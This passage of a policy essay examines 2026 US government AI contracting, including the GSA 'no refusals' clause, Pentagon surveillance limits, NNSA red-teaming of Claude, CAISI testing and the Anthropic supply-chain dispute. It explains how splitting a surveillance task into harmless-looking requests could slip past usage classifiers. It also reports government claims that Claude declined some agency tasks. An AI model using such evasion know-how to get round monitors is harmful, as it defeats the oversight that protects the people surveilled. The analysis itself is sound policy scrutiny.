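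Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the developer's discretionary policies, although the developer would not have to retrain the model. The developer would presumably have had to remove any filter that blocked requests for policy reasons. The draft required "eyes off" handling, under which company staff could review government data only when strictly necessary to run the system or respond to an incident. This would have protected agencies' information but made misuse harder for a developer to notice. The only exception was that an agency and its contractor could agree to revise the licence paragraph for a particular order.

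Industry objected, and GSA published a much narrower version on June 17. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that this version dropped the broad licence and limited the government to the purposes and scope of work in each contract. It kept a "no refusals" requirement, according to Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026).

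GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause applies to new GSA solicitations for products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. The clause overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). For now it is a "class deviation", a departure from the agency's normal regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment.

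This clause is a good example of how companies can influence government without a defense contract. Companies complained publicly about a draft, and GSA removed the term they disliked. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the agency received more than 75 comments over the summer, and that one new definition resembles a proposal made at a July listening session by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University. GSA may have had its own reasons for the changes. Most of the companies' complaints were commercial, about data ownership and liability, so the changes did not specifically advance AI safety. The clause covers only purchases through GSA, so the Pentagon's own agreements remain under the January strategy.

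### One search under each wording

Suppose an analyst in a Pentagon office buys a year of phone location records from a data broker, covering two million people in an American city. She asks a model to match each phone to a home address and list the phones that appeared at three political protests. US agencies have argued that they may buy such records without the warrant they would need to demand them from a phone company. In this example, the department's lawyers take that view and approve the search.

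| Terms | Key wording | Would they permit the search? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon strategy, January 2026 | "any lawful use" | Yes, once the lawyers approve it |
| Anthropic's limit | No mass surveillance of Americans | No, even if the search is legal |
| OpenAI contract, February 2026 | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Probably, if the office puts some limit on the search |
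| OpenAI amendment, March 2026 | No "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with bought data | No, on most readings |
| OpenAI principles, July 2026 | No "mass domestic surveillance" | No, but the principles are not themselves a contract |
| Google and xAI, classified work | "lawful operational use" | Yes, on the published wording |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | "any lawful Government purpose" | Yes, and the model could not refuse because of company policy |
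| GSA redraft, June 2026 | Use within the scope of the contract | Only if the order covers this kind of work |

Small changes to the facts would change some of these answers. If the analyst writes that she is looking for four foreign agents who may have attended the protests, the Pentagon could argue that it is not deliberately monitoring Americans, and OpenAI's March wording leaves some room for that argument. Anthropic would presumably reply that scanning two million Americans to find four foreigners is mass surveillance. Anthropic's limit has the advantage that it does not depend on the analyst's intent, though the parties could still disagree about how many people surveillance must cover to count as "mass".

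If the analyst works for the NSA, OpenAI's published terms do not settle the matter, because the company says the NSA would need a separate agreement. That agreement could have stricter or looser limits.

### When the rules behind a clause change

OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this only for the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date (January 25, 2023) for the duty to test autonomous systems in realistic conditions before using them. The ban on directing weapons depends on what "Department policy" requires, and the text gives no date for that policy. The years in the names of the surveillance statutes are parts of their titles and don't specify a version of the law. An unpublished clause could still freeze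 the other rules.

The Department of Defense directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to control each strike. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons. OpenAI's clause applies where policy "requires human control", so the clause may cover very few cases even under the 2023 directive.

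The directive is also about to become less stable. On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The same memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 policy on AI in national security, which shows how quickly the government can withdraw a rule that a contract relies on.

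The meaning of a contract that follows current policy can therefore change from year to year. A contract that refers to a dated version of the policy avoids this. If a new directive weakened the testing rules, for example, OpenAI could use the dated reference in its contract to insist on the 2023 version for its own models. But the military would then have to follow different versions of one directive depending on whose model it was using, and officials would have good reason to refuse such terms in future.

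Some of the relevant policy is not public. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and states that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". These forecasts do not authorize anyone to build such systems, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But a developer whose contract clause depends on Pentagon policy needs to know when that policy changes, and might learn of a change from a journalist.

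### Seeing a breach and acting on it

On a classified network, the developer may have no idea what users are doing. Anthropic says this was the case when Claude ran inside a partner's platform. OpenAI says its cloud deployment, with classifiers it runs itself, lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

OpenAI's ability to monitor how its model is used is probably the strongest part of the agreement, but monitoring can still miss surveillance. An analyst with location records could ask the model to turn coordinates into addresses on Monday and to sort a list by number of visits on Wednesday, then do the final matching in ordinary software. Each request looks harmless, so a classifier would have to connect them to detect the surveillance. If one of OpenAI's cleared engineers did notice, she could raise it inside the program, but secrecy rules would stop her from telling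 the public.

OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only model cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because those need a model on the device. This is right for a drone that has lost contact with its base. I am less sure it is right for a weapon with a working data link, which could in principle take instructions from a model hundreds of miles away. In that case, the protection comes from the contract clause and the classifiers, which have the weaknesses already described.

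A developer may know little about how the military uses its model. A strike in Minab, Iran, hit an elementary school next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base and killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon opened an investigation. In June 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, and that such a use would not have crossed the company's limits.

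His statement shows how narrow the limits are, though it is not evidence that Claude played any part. If software helps find a target and an officer approves the strike, even a terrible mistake breaks neither of Anthropic's limits, because the weapon is not fully autonomous and nobody has surveilled Americans. The limits therefore offer almost nothing to someone who mainly fears that AI will cause errors in ordinary targeting. They address the uses the company considered most dangerous. A clause covering targeting errors would be a different kind of term, because it would need to set standards for accuracy and testing.

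Even a developer that discovers a breach may have trouble acting on it. In NSPM-11, Trump told national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year.

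Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads this part of the White House memorandum as an order to end contracts with companies "that wish to limit how the government uses their products". The wording is narrower and covers only the power to stop or alter a system. A classifier that blocks forbidden requests gives a developer that power, but a contract term alone does not. Taken literally, the memorandum is therefore stricter about limits the developer can enforce than about limits that exist only in a contract. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over its safeguards, unless the government has approved them in advance, which would itself somewhat limit that discretion.

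### Contracts as a substitute for legislation

There is a strong case against using procurement contracts to set limits on military use of AI. A contract restricts the use of one company's model, and the Pentagon can give the forbidden task to another supplier. The text is often secret. The people it is supposed to protect, such as the protesters in the example, are not parties to it and would struggle to enforce it even if they found out. The limits end when the contract does. Company executives choose which uses to forbid without any input from voters, and Anthropic had two limits while OpenAI had three. A statute would bind every agency and supplier, and it would stay in force after the contracts expired.

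The reply is that Anthropic had no statute to point to. Claude was already running on classified networks, Hegseth had set a deadline of 5 p.m. on a Friday in February, and Congress was not going to legislate by then. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved rules that summer, but in February the company could only sign, refuse or leave. On this view, it is a bit unfair to criticize a contract term for not being a law, because it is meant as a stopgap.

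I find the reply mostly convincing as a defense of Anthropic's decision, but much less so as a defense of its method. The refusal kept Claude out of uses the company objected to, but it did not stop the Pentagon from seeking another model for them. OpenAI seems to have seen this problem, because it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, which would have made one supplier's limits closer to a general rule. Nothing in the published summary of the May agreements, "lawful operational use", indicates that this happened.

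The government's consent weakens the complaint that contract limits are undemocratic. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told Hendrix that the government was demanding something that went against the terms of service in the company's contract. Officials had accepted those terms when they signed. A supplier that enforces them has not seized power over military operations, though the government is free to seek different terms in its next contract.

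Procurement can also work more like legislation than the Pentagon's deals do. The Pentagon made "any lawful use" its standard through an internal memorandum, while the General Services Administration wrote one clause for many suppliers, published the drafts and changed them after hearing objections. It used this process mainly to protect government data, but an agency could use the same process to write limits on surveillance that bind every supplier equally.

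To legislate limits, Congress has to know what it is regulating, and companies are one of the few sources it can ask when the Pentagon does not answer. On November 20, 2026, Trump ordered all federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring's summary of the order, contractors must also withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged. A developer that wants Congress to set the limits may now need the administration's permission to show it the correspondence in which the current limits were negotiated.

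## Joint testing, cleared staff and advisers

Officials and developers also learn from each other outside contract negotiations, through joint tests and people who move between government and AI companies. A nuclear weapons agency can tell a developer which questions from chatbot users are worrying, and the developer can show officials what an unreleased model can do. When a developer gets officials' attention this way, a contract is responsible only if the test or hire depended on it.

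### From red-teaming to a nuclear classifier

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, began testing whether Claude would help people develop nuclear weapons. Its specialists "red-teamed" the model, playing the attacker and trying to make it fail. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that they worked in a top secret environment, starting with Claude 3 Sonnet and moving on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had run in such an environment.

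A company would struggle to run this test alone. Graders need to know the right answers about weapon design, and US law treats most of that information as secret from the moment anyone produces it. An amateur might mistake a confident but wrong answer for a dangerous one, or overlook a short hint that a weapons designer would recognise as the hard part. Even the test questions are sensitive, because they show which parts of weapon design are difficult.

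After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic's staff, who used it to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear subjects. Anthropic says the hardest part was checking the classifier, since the NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples the NNSA provided and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

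In the reported test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. The test set had more than 300 prompts, all synthetic, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, the 3.8% error rate and the 5.2% miss rate imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful (0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73). In a set of 300, that would be roughly 219 harmful prompts, 11 of them missed, and 81 benign ones.

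Zero false alarms in 81 benign conversations doesn't establish that the false alarm rate is near zero, because a classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of such conversations would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 81. Real traffic also differs greatly from the test set, since almost everyone who discusses nuclear subjects is harmless. If 100,000 conversations touched on the topic and ten were real attempts to get help with a weapon, a classifier with the reported detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag nine or ten of the attempts and about 1,000 innocent conversations.

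The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic, flagging people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, then identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is a fair test of whether it works outside the laboratory, but the red-teamers used deliberately alarming prompts, and someone trying to hide a weapons project would presumably be more careful.

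Heidy Khlaaf, whose background is in nuclear safety, doubts that the classifier protects anyone. The AI Now Institute, where she is chief AI scientist, summarises her view that it is both "a magic trick and security theater" because a model that never had nuclear secrets in its training data cannot reveal any. Her argument is strong against the idea that Claude might recite a classified design, but weaker against the possibility that a capable model could help someone combine published physics and engineering into something unpublished. The NNSA's specialists could judge how capable Claude was of this, but their findings are not public.

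The project changed Anthropic's product. The government taught the company what to look for, and the company built a filter. That may well be good for safety, but it is an example of the state influencing a developer, and defenders of the contracts need to show influence in the other direction. Officials presumably learned a good deal about Claude too, but no government decision is known to have changed as a result.

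The tests also began seven months before Anthropic's deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, so that deal cannot have led to them. If anything, the testing helped Anthropic sell its services. When Anthropic later sought wider arrangements with the Energy Department for scientific research, it listed the classifier among their past projects together.

The dispute over military contracts then put the safety work in doubt, even though the testing doesn't require such a contract. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports, citing an NNSA spokesperson, that the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of Claude after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology. The dispute was about autonomous weapons and surveillance, which have nothing to do with whether a chatbot helps someone build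 a bomb.

### The Commerce Department's testing agreements

On August 29, 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, study their risks with the companies and suggest safety improvements, in collaboration with its British counterpart (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). They did not involve a sale and gave the institute no power to delay a release.

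The Trump administration kept the arrangement but changed its purpose. In June 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", according to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, and the new centre would also assess foreign AI systems. Testing continued, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary work that began as consultations and grew into access to models at several stages of development.

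Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined CAISI's testing agreements on May 5, 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their earlier agreements to fit the administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often provide versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, which lets evaluators see what a model could do for someone who got around its refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

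On June 24, Meta had still not signed an agreement to let the US government test its AI models, and the White House was publicly urging it to do so (Hale, 2026, *We hope to sign the agreement soon*). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted every major US frontier developer as a participant, although Meta had not signed. The agreements are legally voluntary, but a company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House might not feel entirely free to decline.

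CAISI also gives developers a way to reach defense officials. Evaluators from other agencies can take part in its tests, and they send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. When the Commerce Department set up the task force in November 2024, its members included the NSA and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which signed the $200 million agreements eight months later. A developer without a Pentagon contract could therefore show its test results to the Pentagon's AI buyers.

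| Arrangement | Began | Form | Rests on a procurement contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA tests of Claude | April 2024 | Voluntary partnership | Apparently not |
| OpenAI and Anthropic with the AI Safety Institute, later CAISI | August 2024 | Non-binding memoranda, since renegotiated | No |
| Briefings, tabletop exercises and risk forecasting for the Pentagon | July 2025 | Clauses in the prototype agreements | Yes |
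| OpenAI engineers inside military units | February 2026 | Contract amendment | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI with CAISI | May 2026 | Voluntary agreements | No |

The order of events also shows that a developer can have either a testing agreement or a Pentagon contract without the other. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing almost a year before the Pentagon's July 2025 awards. Google and xAI received those awards but announced testing agreements with CAISI only ten months later. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while the Pentagon was treating the company as a security risk.

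Contracts may still help indirectly. To get a facility clearance, a company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it, normally because particular work requires access to secrets. A developer that has cleared staff and buildings for a defense contract can more easily join a classified test or understand a classified finding. But much of what CAISI does, such as measuring how well a model can hack, does not require clearances.

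CAISI's position has become much weaker. The White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, four days after he became its director. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares for the job. Officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Tom's Hardware. His successor resigned after a few months. According to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

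CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors. Some people told the Associated Press that this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics feared that political staff would soften its findings to suit the industry. Both could happen, and developers might then gain access to more powerful policymakers while the evidence those policymakers receive becomes less reliable.

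### Directors, reservists and advisers

OpenAI put a former intelligence chief on its board before it had a major Pentagon contract. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the NSA and US Cyber Command until February 2024, became a director that June and joined the board's safety and security committee. OpenAI wanted his help protecting its systems from attackers, which is a sensible reason to appoint him. As a director, he has a legal duty to the company. His seat gives a career military officer a say in OpenAI's safety decisions, but it does not oblige anyone in government to listen to OpenAI.

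In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was then advising Thinking Machines Lab. They were to advise the Army part-time on technology, and the Army said it would keep them away from projects that could benefit their employers. OpenAI announced its $200 million Pentagon pilot three days after their commissioning ceremony.

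A rule against conflicts of interest can keep an officer out of a purchasing decision, but it probably can't stop him from learning what frustrates the Army about AI, or stop the Army from absorbing his general view of the technology. He might use his position to warn generals that models make things up or to persuade them to adopt AI faster, and nothing about the commission makes the warning more likely.

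In August 2025, Anthropic set up a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council with members from both parties. They included the former senators Roy Blunt, a Republican, and Jon Tester, a Democrat, as well as Patrick Shanahan, who was acting defense secretary in Trump's first term. Two other members, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, had run the NNSA. Few groups would have better access to security officials, but seven months later the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The council did not prevent that designation, though it may have softened other disputes that never became public.

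Anthropic also hired several people from the Biden administration. Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, came to lead its national security policy. Elizabeth Kelly, who was director of the AI Safety Institute when it signed its agreement with Anthropic, joined the company in 2025. Trump officials held such hires against Anthropic and took them as a sign that it sided with their political opponents. They were also suspicious of an outside cybersecurity expert whom Anthropic had enlisted. In June 2026, after a dispute between the company and the White House in which Anthropic's models went offline, the administration regarded this expert as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

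OpenAI's experience suggests that hiring Biden officials was not enough to ruin a company's standing with the government. Caroline Zier, the former Pentagon official who leads its national security initiatives, had worked for Biden's defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, yet OpenAI kept and expanded its Pentagon work. Such hiring probably hurt Anthropic more because the company was already calling for stronger regulation and refusing the Pentagon's terms, so officials who disliked its positions could attribute them to partisanship.

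Developers can also argue about security policy in public, which does not require a contract. At a Hudson Institute conference in November 2026, for example, Zier urged caution about what the United States shares in any AI talks with China, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### What research on the revolving door has found

The movement of staff between agencies and the companies they buy from or regulate, usually called the revolving door, is much older than the AI industry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about 1,700 former senior and acquisition officials of the Pentagon at 14 large defense contractors in 2019. The count shows how common such moves are, but not what the contractors gained from them.

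Economists have measured part of the gain among lobbyists. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The departure didn't change what the lobbyists knew about policy, so clients must have been paying for the connection. Anthropic's Biden-era hires fit this pattern. They still had their expertise in 2025, but many of the officials they knew had left government, and their old connections had become a liability with the new officials.

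Officials may also change their behaviour before they leave. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other likely employers, and the patents they granted were of lower quality. An official who evaluates AI models and hopes to work for a developer has a similar temptation to be lenient. Kelly's case is not evidence that anyone was lenient for this reason. OpenAI signed an agreement with the institute on the same day, and the memoranda obliged the companies to offer access without giving them anything as valuable as a patent.

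However, *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) found that the prospect of a private job generally went with tougher enforcement among 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets. The lawyers apparently wanted to show their skill, although there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington. A model evaluator might likewise impress a future employer by finding a flaw that the company had missed.

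None of these researchers studied AI companies or asked whether former officials pass on warnings about safety. Their results suggest only that hiring people with connections benefits a company, at least while their contacts hold office. A company can use those connections to argue for testing rules or for a larger contract. The US also bars many former senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year or more, so at first a new hire may mainly help colleagues understand how officials there think. In that case, the company would understand the Pentagon better well before the hire helped Pentagon officials understand AI.

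### What cleared staff cannot tell the public

The secrecy of the nuclear tests keeps important information from the public. Anthropic published its classifier's error rates but not what the NNSA found when it red-teamed Claude, so outsiders do not know whether any version of the model offered real help with a nuclear weapon. That fact would matter much more than the classifier's accuracy to a legislator deciding how strictly to regulate AI.

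The usual reply is that without clearances and classified partners, the company would know nothing either. This is largely right for nuclear weapons. The NNSA could not have asked its questions in public without showing people which questions to ask, and Anthropic could not have built the same classifier without the NNSA's list. A safeguard that outsiders cannot fully check is still better than none, as long as nobody treats it as proof that the model is safe.

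The reply is much less convincing for other subjects. Academics can test a public model's hacking skills on their own computers. An agency could publish how often a model makes up facts in military briefings without revealing the briefings, and that error rate is not dangerous knowledge in the way a bomb design is. Even the NNSA rewrote its knowledge at a level it could share with Anthropic. It could perhaps do the same for its results, with one sentence on whether the model gave more help than the published literature and another on whether the developer fixed the problem.

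Some of the secrecy around testing has little to do with classification. CAISI used to publish reports on how particular systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month but had not released it by September 10. Developers could publish more of their own unclassified results without waiting for CAISI or the White House. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, but a larger budget would not by itself make the findings public.

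Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the claim that security agencies listen to developers who work with them. A cleared engineer could talk an officer out of a reckless use of AI without anyone outside the room knowing. The lack of public examples is therefore only weak evidence that this never happens, but it is no reason to assume that it does, especially since the companies making the claim profit from the work. Cleared members and staff of Congress's intelligence and armed services committees could ask for notes from these meetings and compare them with what the agencies did next.

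## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The government excluded Anthropic in early 2026 despite the company's clearances, well-connected advisers and early lead on classified networks. Two courts have since examined the government's reasons and disagree about them. Other developers need to know which court is right, because Anthropic may have been excluded for refusing a contract term, for criticising the government, or for political quarrels that had little to do with the contract.

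### From contract talks to an ultimatum

The dispute over terms began in fall 2025, before the Venezuela raid that many people blame for it. Pentagon officials were discussing with Anthropic whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and they told the company to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Between December 4 and March 4, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. The August 2026 order by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the most detailed account of the talks.

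Amodei argued partly on technical grounds, telling Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that using it for surveillance could collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Michael later told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a contractor that supplies the Pentagon's operational software. Lin's account does not name the operation, though the timing fits the Venezuela raid in January. Nobody has established whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, doubted that the job was legal, or had some other worry. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use. By late February, neither side was claiming that the operation had crossed Anthropic's limits.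 Amodei told the Pentagon before February 27 that the company had no objection to it, and Michael wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use.

Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12. In their emails, he and Michael each complained about the press coverage.

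On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the limits. That law lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. The threats make more sense as bargaining pressure than as assessments of Claude, since one implies that it is too dangerous to buy and the other that it is too important to do without.

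Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 the next afternoon, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on Claude. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

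The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI platform that day, and State Department officials told colleagues to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The nuclear weapons agency, which had helped Anthropic build its classifier, sent the company stop-work orders.

### Two statutes with different reach

Hegseth's post went much further than anything he later signed. Anthropic received the formal notices on March 4. The law firm Jones Walker explains that Hegseth signed two designation letters on the same day, each under a different statute, and that Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The table below draws on Lin's order and the D.C. Circuit's ruling upholding the second designation, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

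| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | Any federal agency head |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or otherwise to "manipulate" a product |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the company from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | Bar contracts with the company and subcontracts that use it for Pentagon work |
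| Notice to the company first | Not part of the statute's own steps | Required, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down August 27, 2026 | Upheld September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |

Neither statute covers a defense contractor's other business. Suppose a shipbuilder uses Claude to answer emails from the buyers of its civilian ferries. Hegseth told it to stop in his post, but it may continue under both formal designations. Lin called the wider ban a "secondary boycott" and held that Hegseth had no authority to impose it. Companies that read his post in February could not have known this, and some may have cancelled contracts that the law did not restrict.

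The Pentagon also prepared the paperwork after the announcement. Both statutes require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and § 3252 requires consultation with procurement officials beforehand. On March 2, three days after the posts, Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the § 3252 designation. Lin found nothing in the record about which lesser measures the Pentagon had considered. The 17 former security officials who want the appeals court to rehear the case make the same complaint, describing the sequence as "conclusion first and justification later", according to MeriTalk. On the morning of March 4, a day after Hegseth had signed, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

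### The losses Anthropic claims

In March, Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By October, the company was saying that the blacklisting had already cost it billions in lost business, CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reported. Nobody outside the company has checked either figure. The first was a forecast Anthropic made to get an emergency order, so it had a strong incentive to include contracts that were merely in doubt.

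Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public, which became available in full in October 2026, discloses the dispute to investors, who can sue if the company misleads them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists the Pentagon among the risks in the prospectus. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) adds that companies, especially government contractors, routinely warn that policy changes could hurt them. A risk factor is a warning about what may happen, and lawyers tend to include anything that could plausibly matter. The Pentagon's inclusion supports the claim that Anthropic still considers the government's hostility a commercial problem, but it does not support any particular estimate of the money at stake.

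Anthropic could bear the loss. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, and its cash at $131 billion. Revenue rose by about $5 billion that quarter (16.8 − 16.8 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 5.2) while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, though it might have risen faster without the designation. A developer with a tenth of Anthropic's revenue and a few large customers among defense contractors would find it much harder to decide to refuse.

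### The government's case

A language model is harder for an army to inspect than a rifle, and its developer chooses what it will decline to do. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, which includes principles about values such as privacy and political freedom. The Pentagon cannot tell from Claude's weights which orders those principles would lead the model to refuse, so it has to find out by testing requests. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

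The government argued that Claude had already declined certain tasks for the Pentagon and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to Courthouse News. It could also point to the executive's questions about the overseas operation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* quotes a passage of the appeals ruling that describes "alarm" at the Pentagon and its contractor, both of which feared that Anthropic might make its software stop working and put troops in danger.

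According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. His worry is understandable. A commander whose base is under attack from dozens of armed boats might have more targets than his officers can approve one by one, and want a system built on Claude to choose targets and fire. If the model refuses, he loses a weapon when he most needs it. If he has to call Anthropic first, the attack may be over before anyone answers. Even if the company would always say yes, he cannot plan a defense that depends on permission he does not yet have.

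The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that the main issue was trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines". A company that already forbids two uses may later forbid a third. Unlike a decision not to buy from Anthropic, the designation also covers subcontractors, so it keeps Claude from reaching the Pentagon inside another company's product. Congress wrote § 4713 to cover a "risk" that someone may interfere, so the Pentagon did not have to wait for a model to fail in combat.

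### Anthropic's answer

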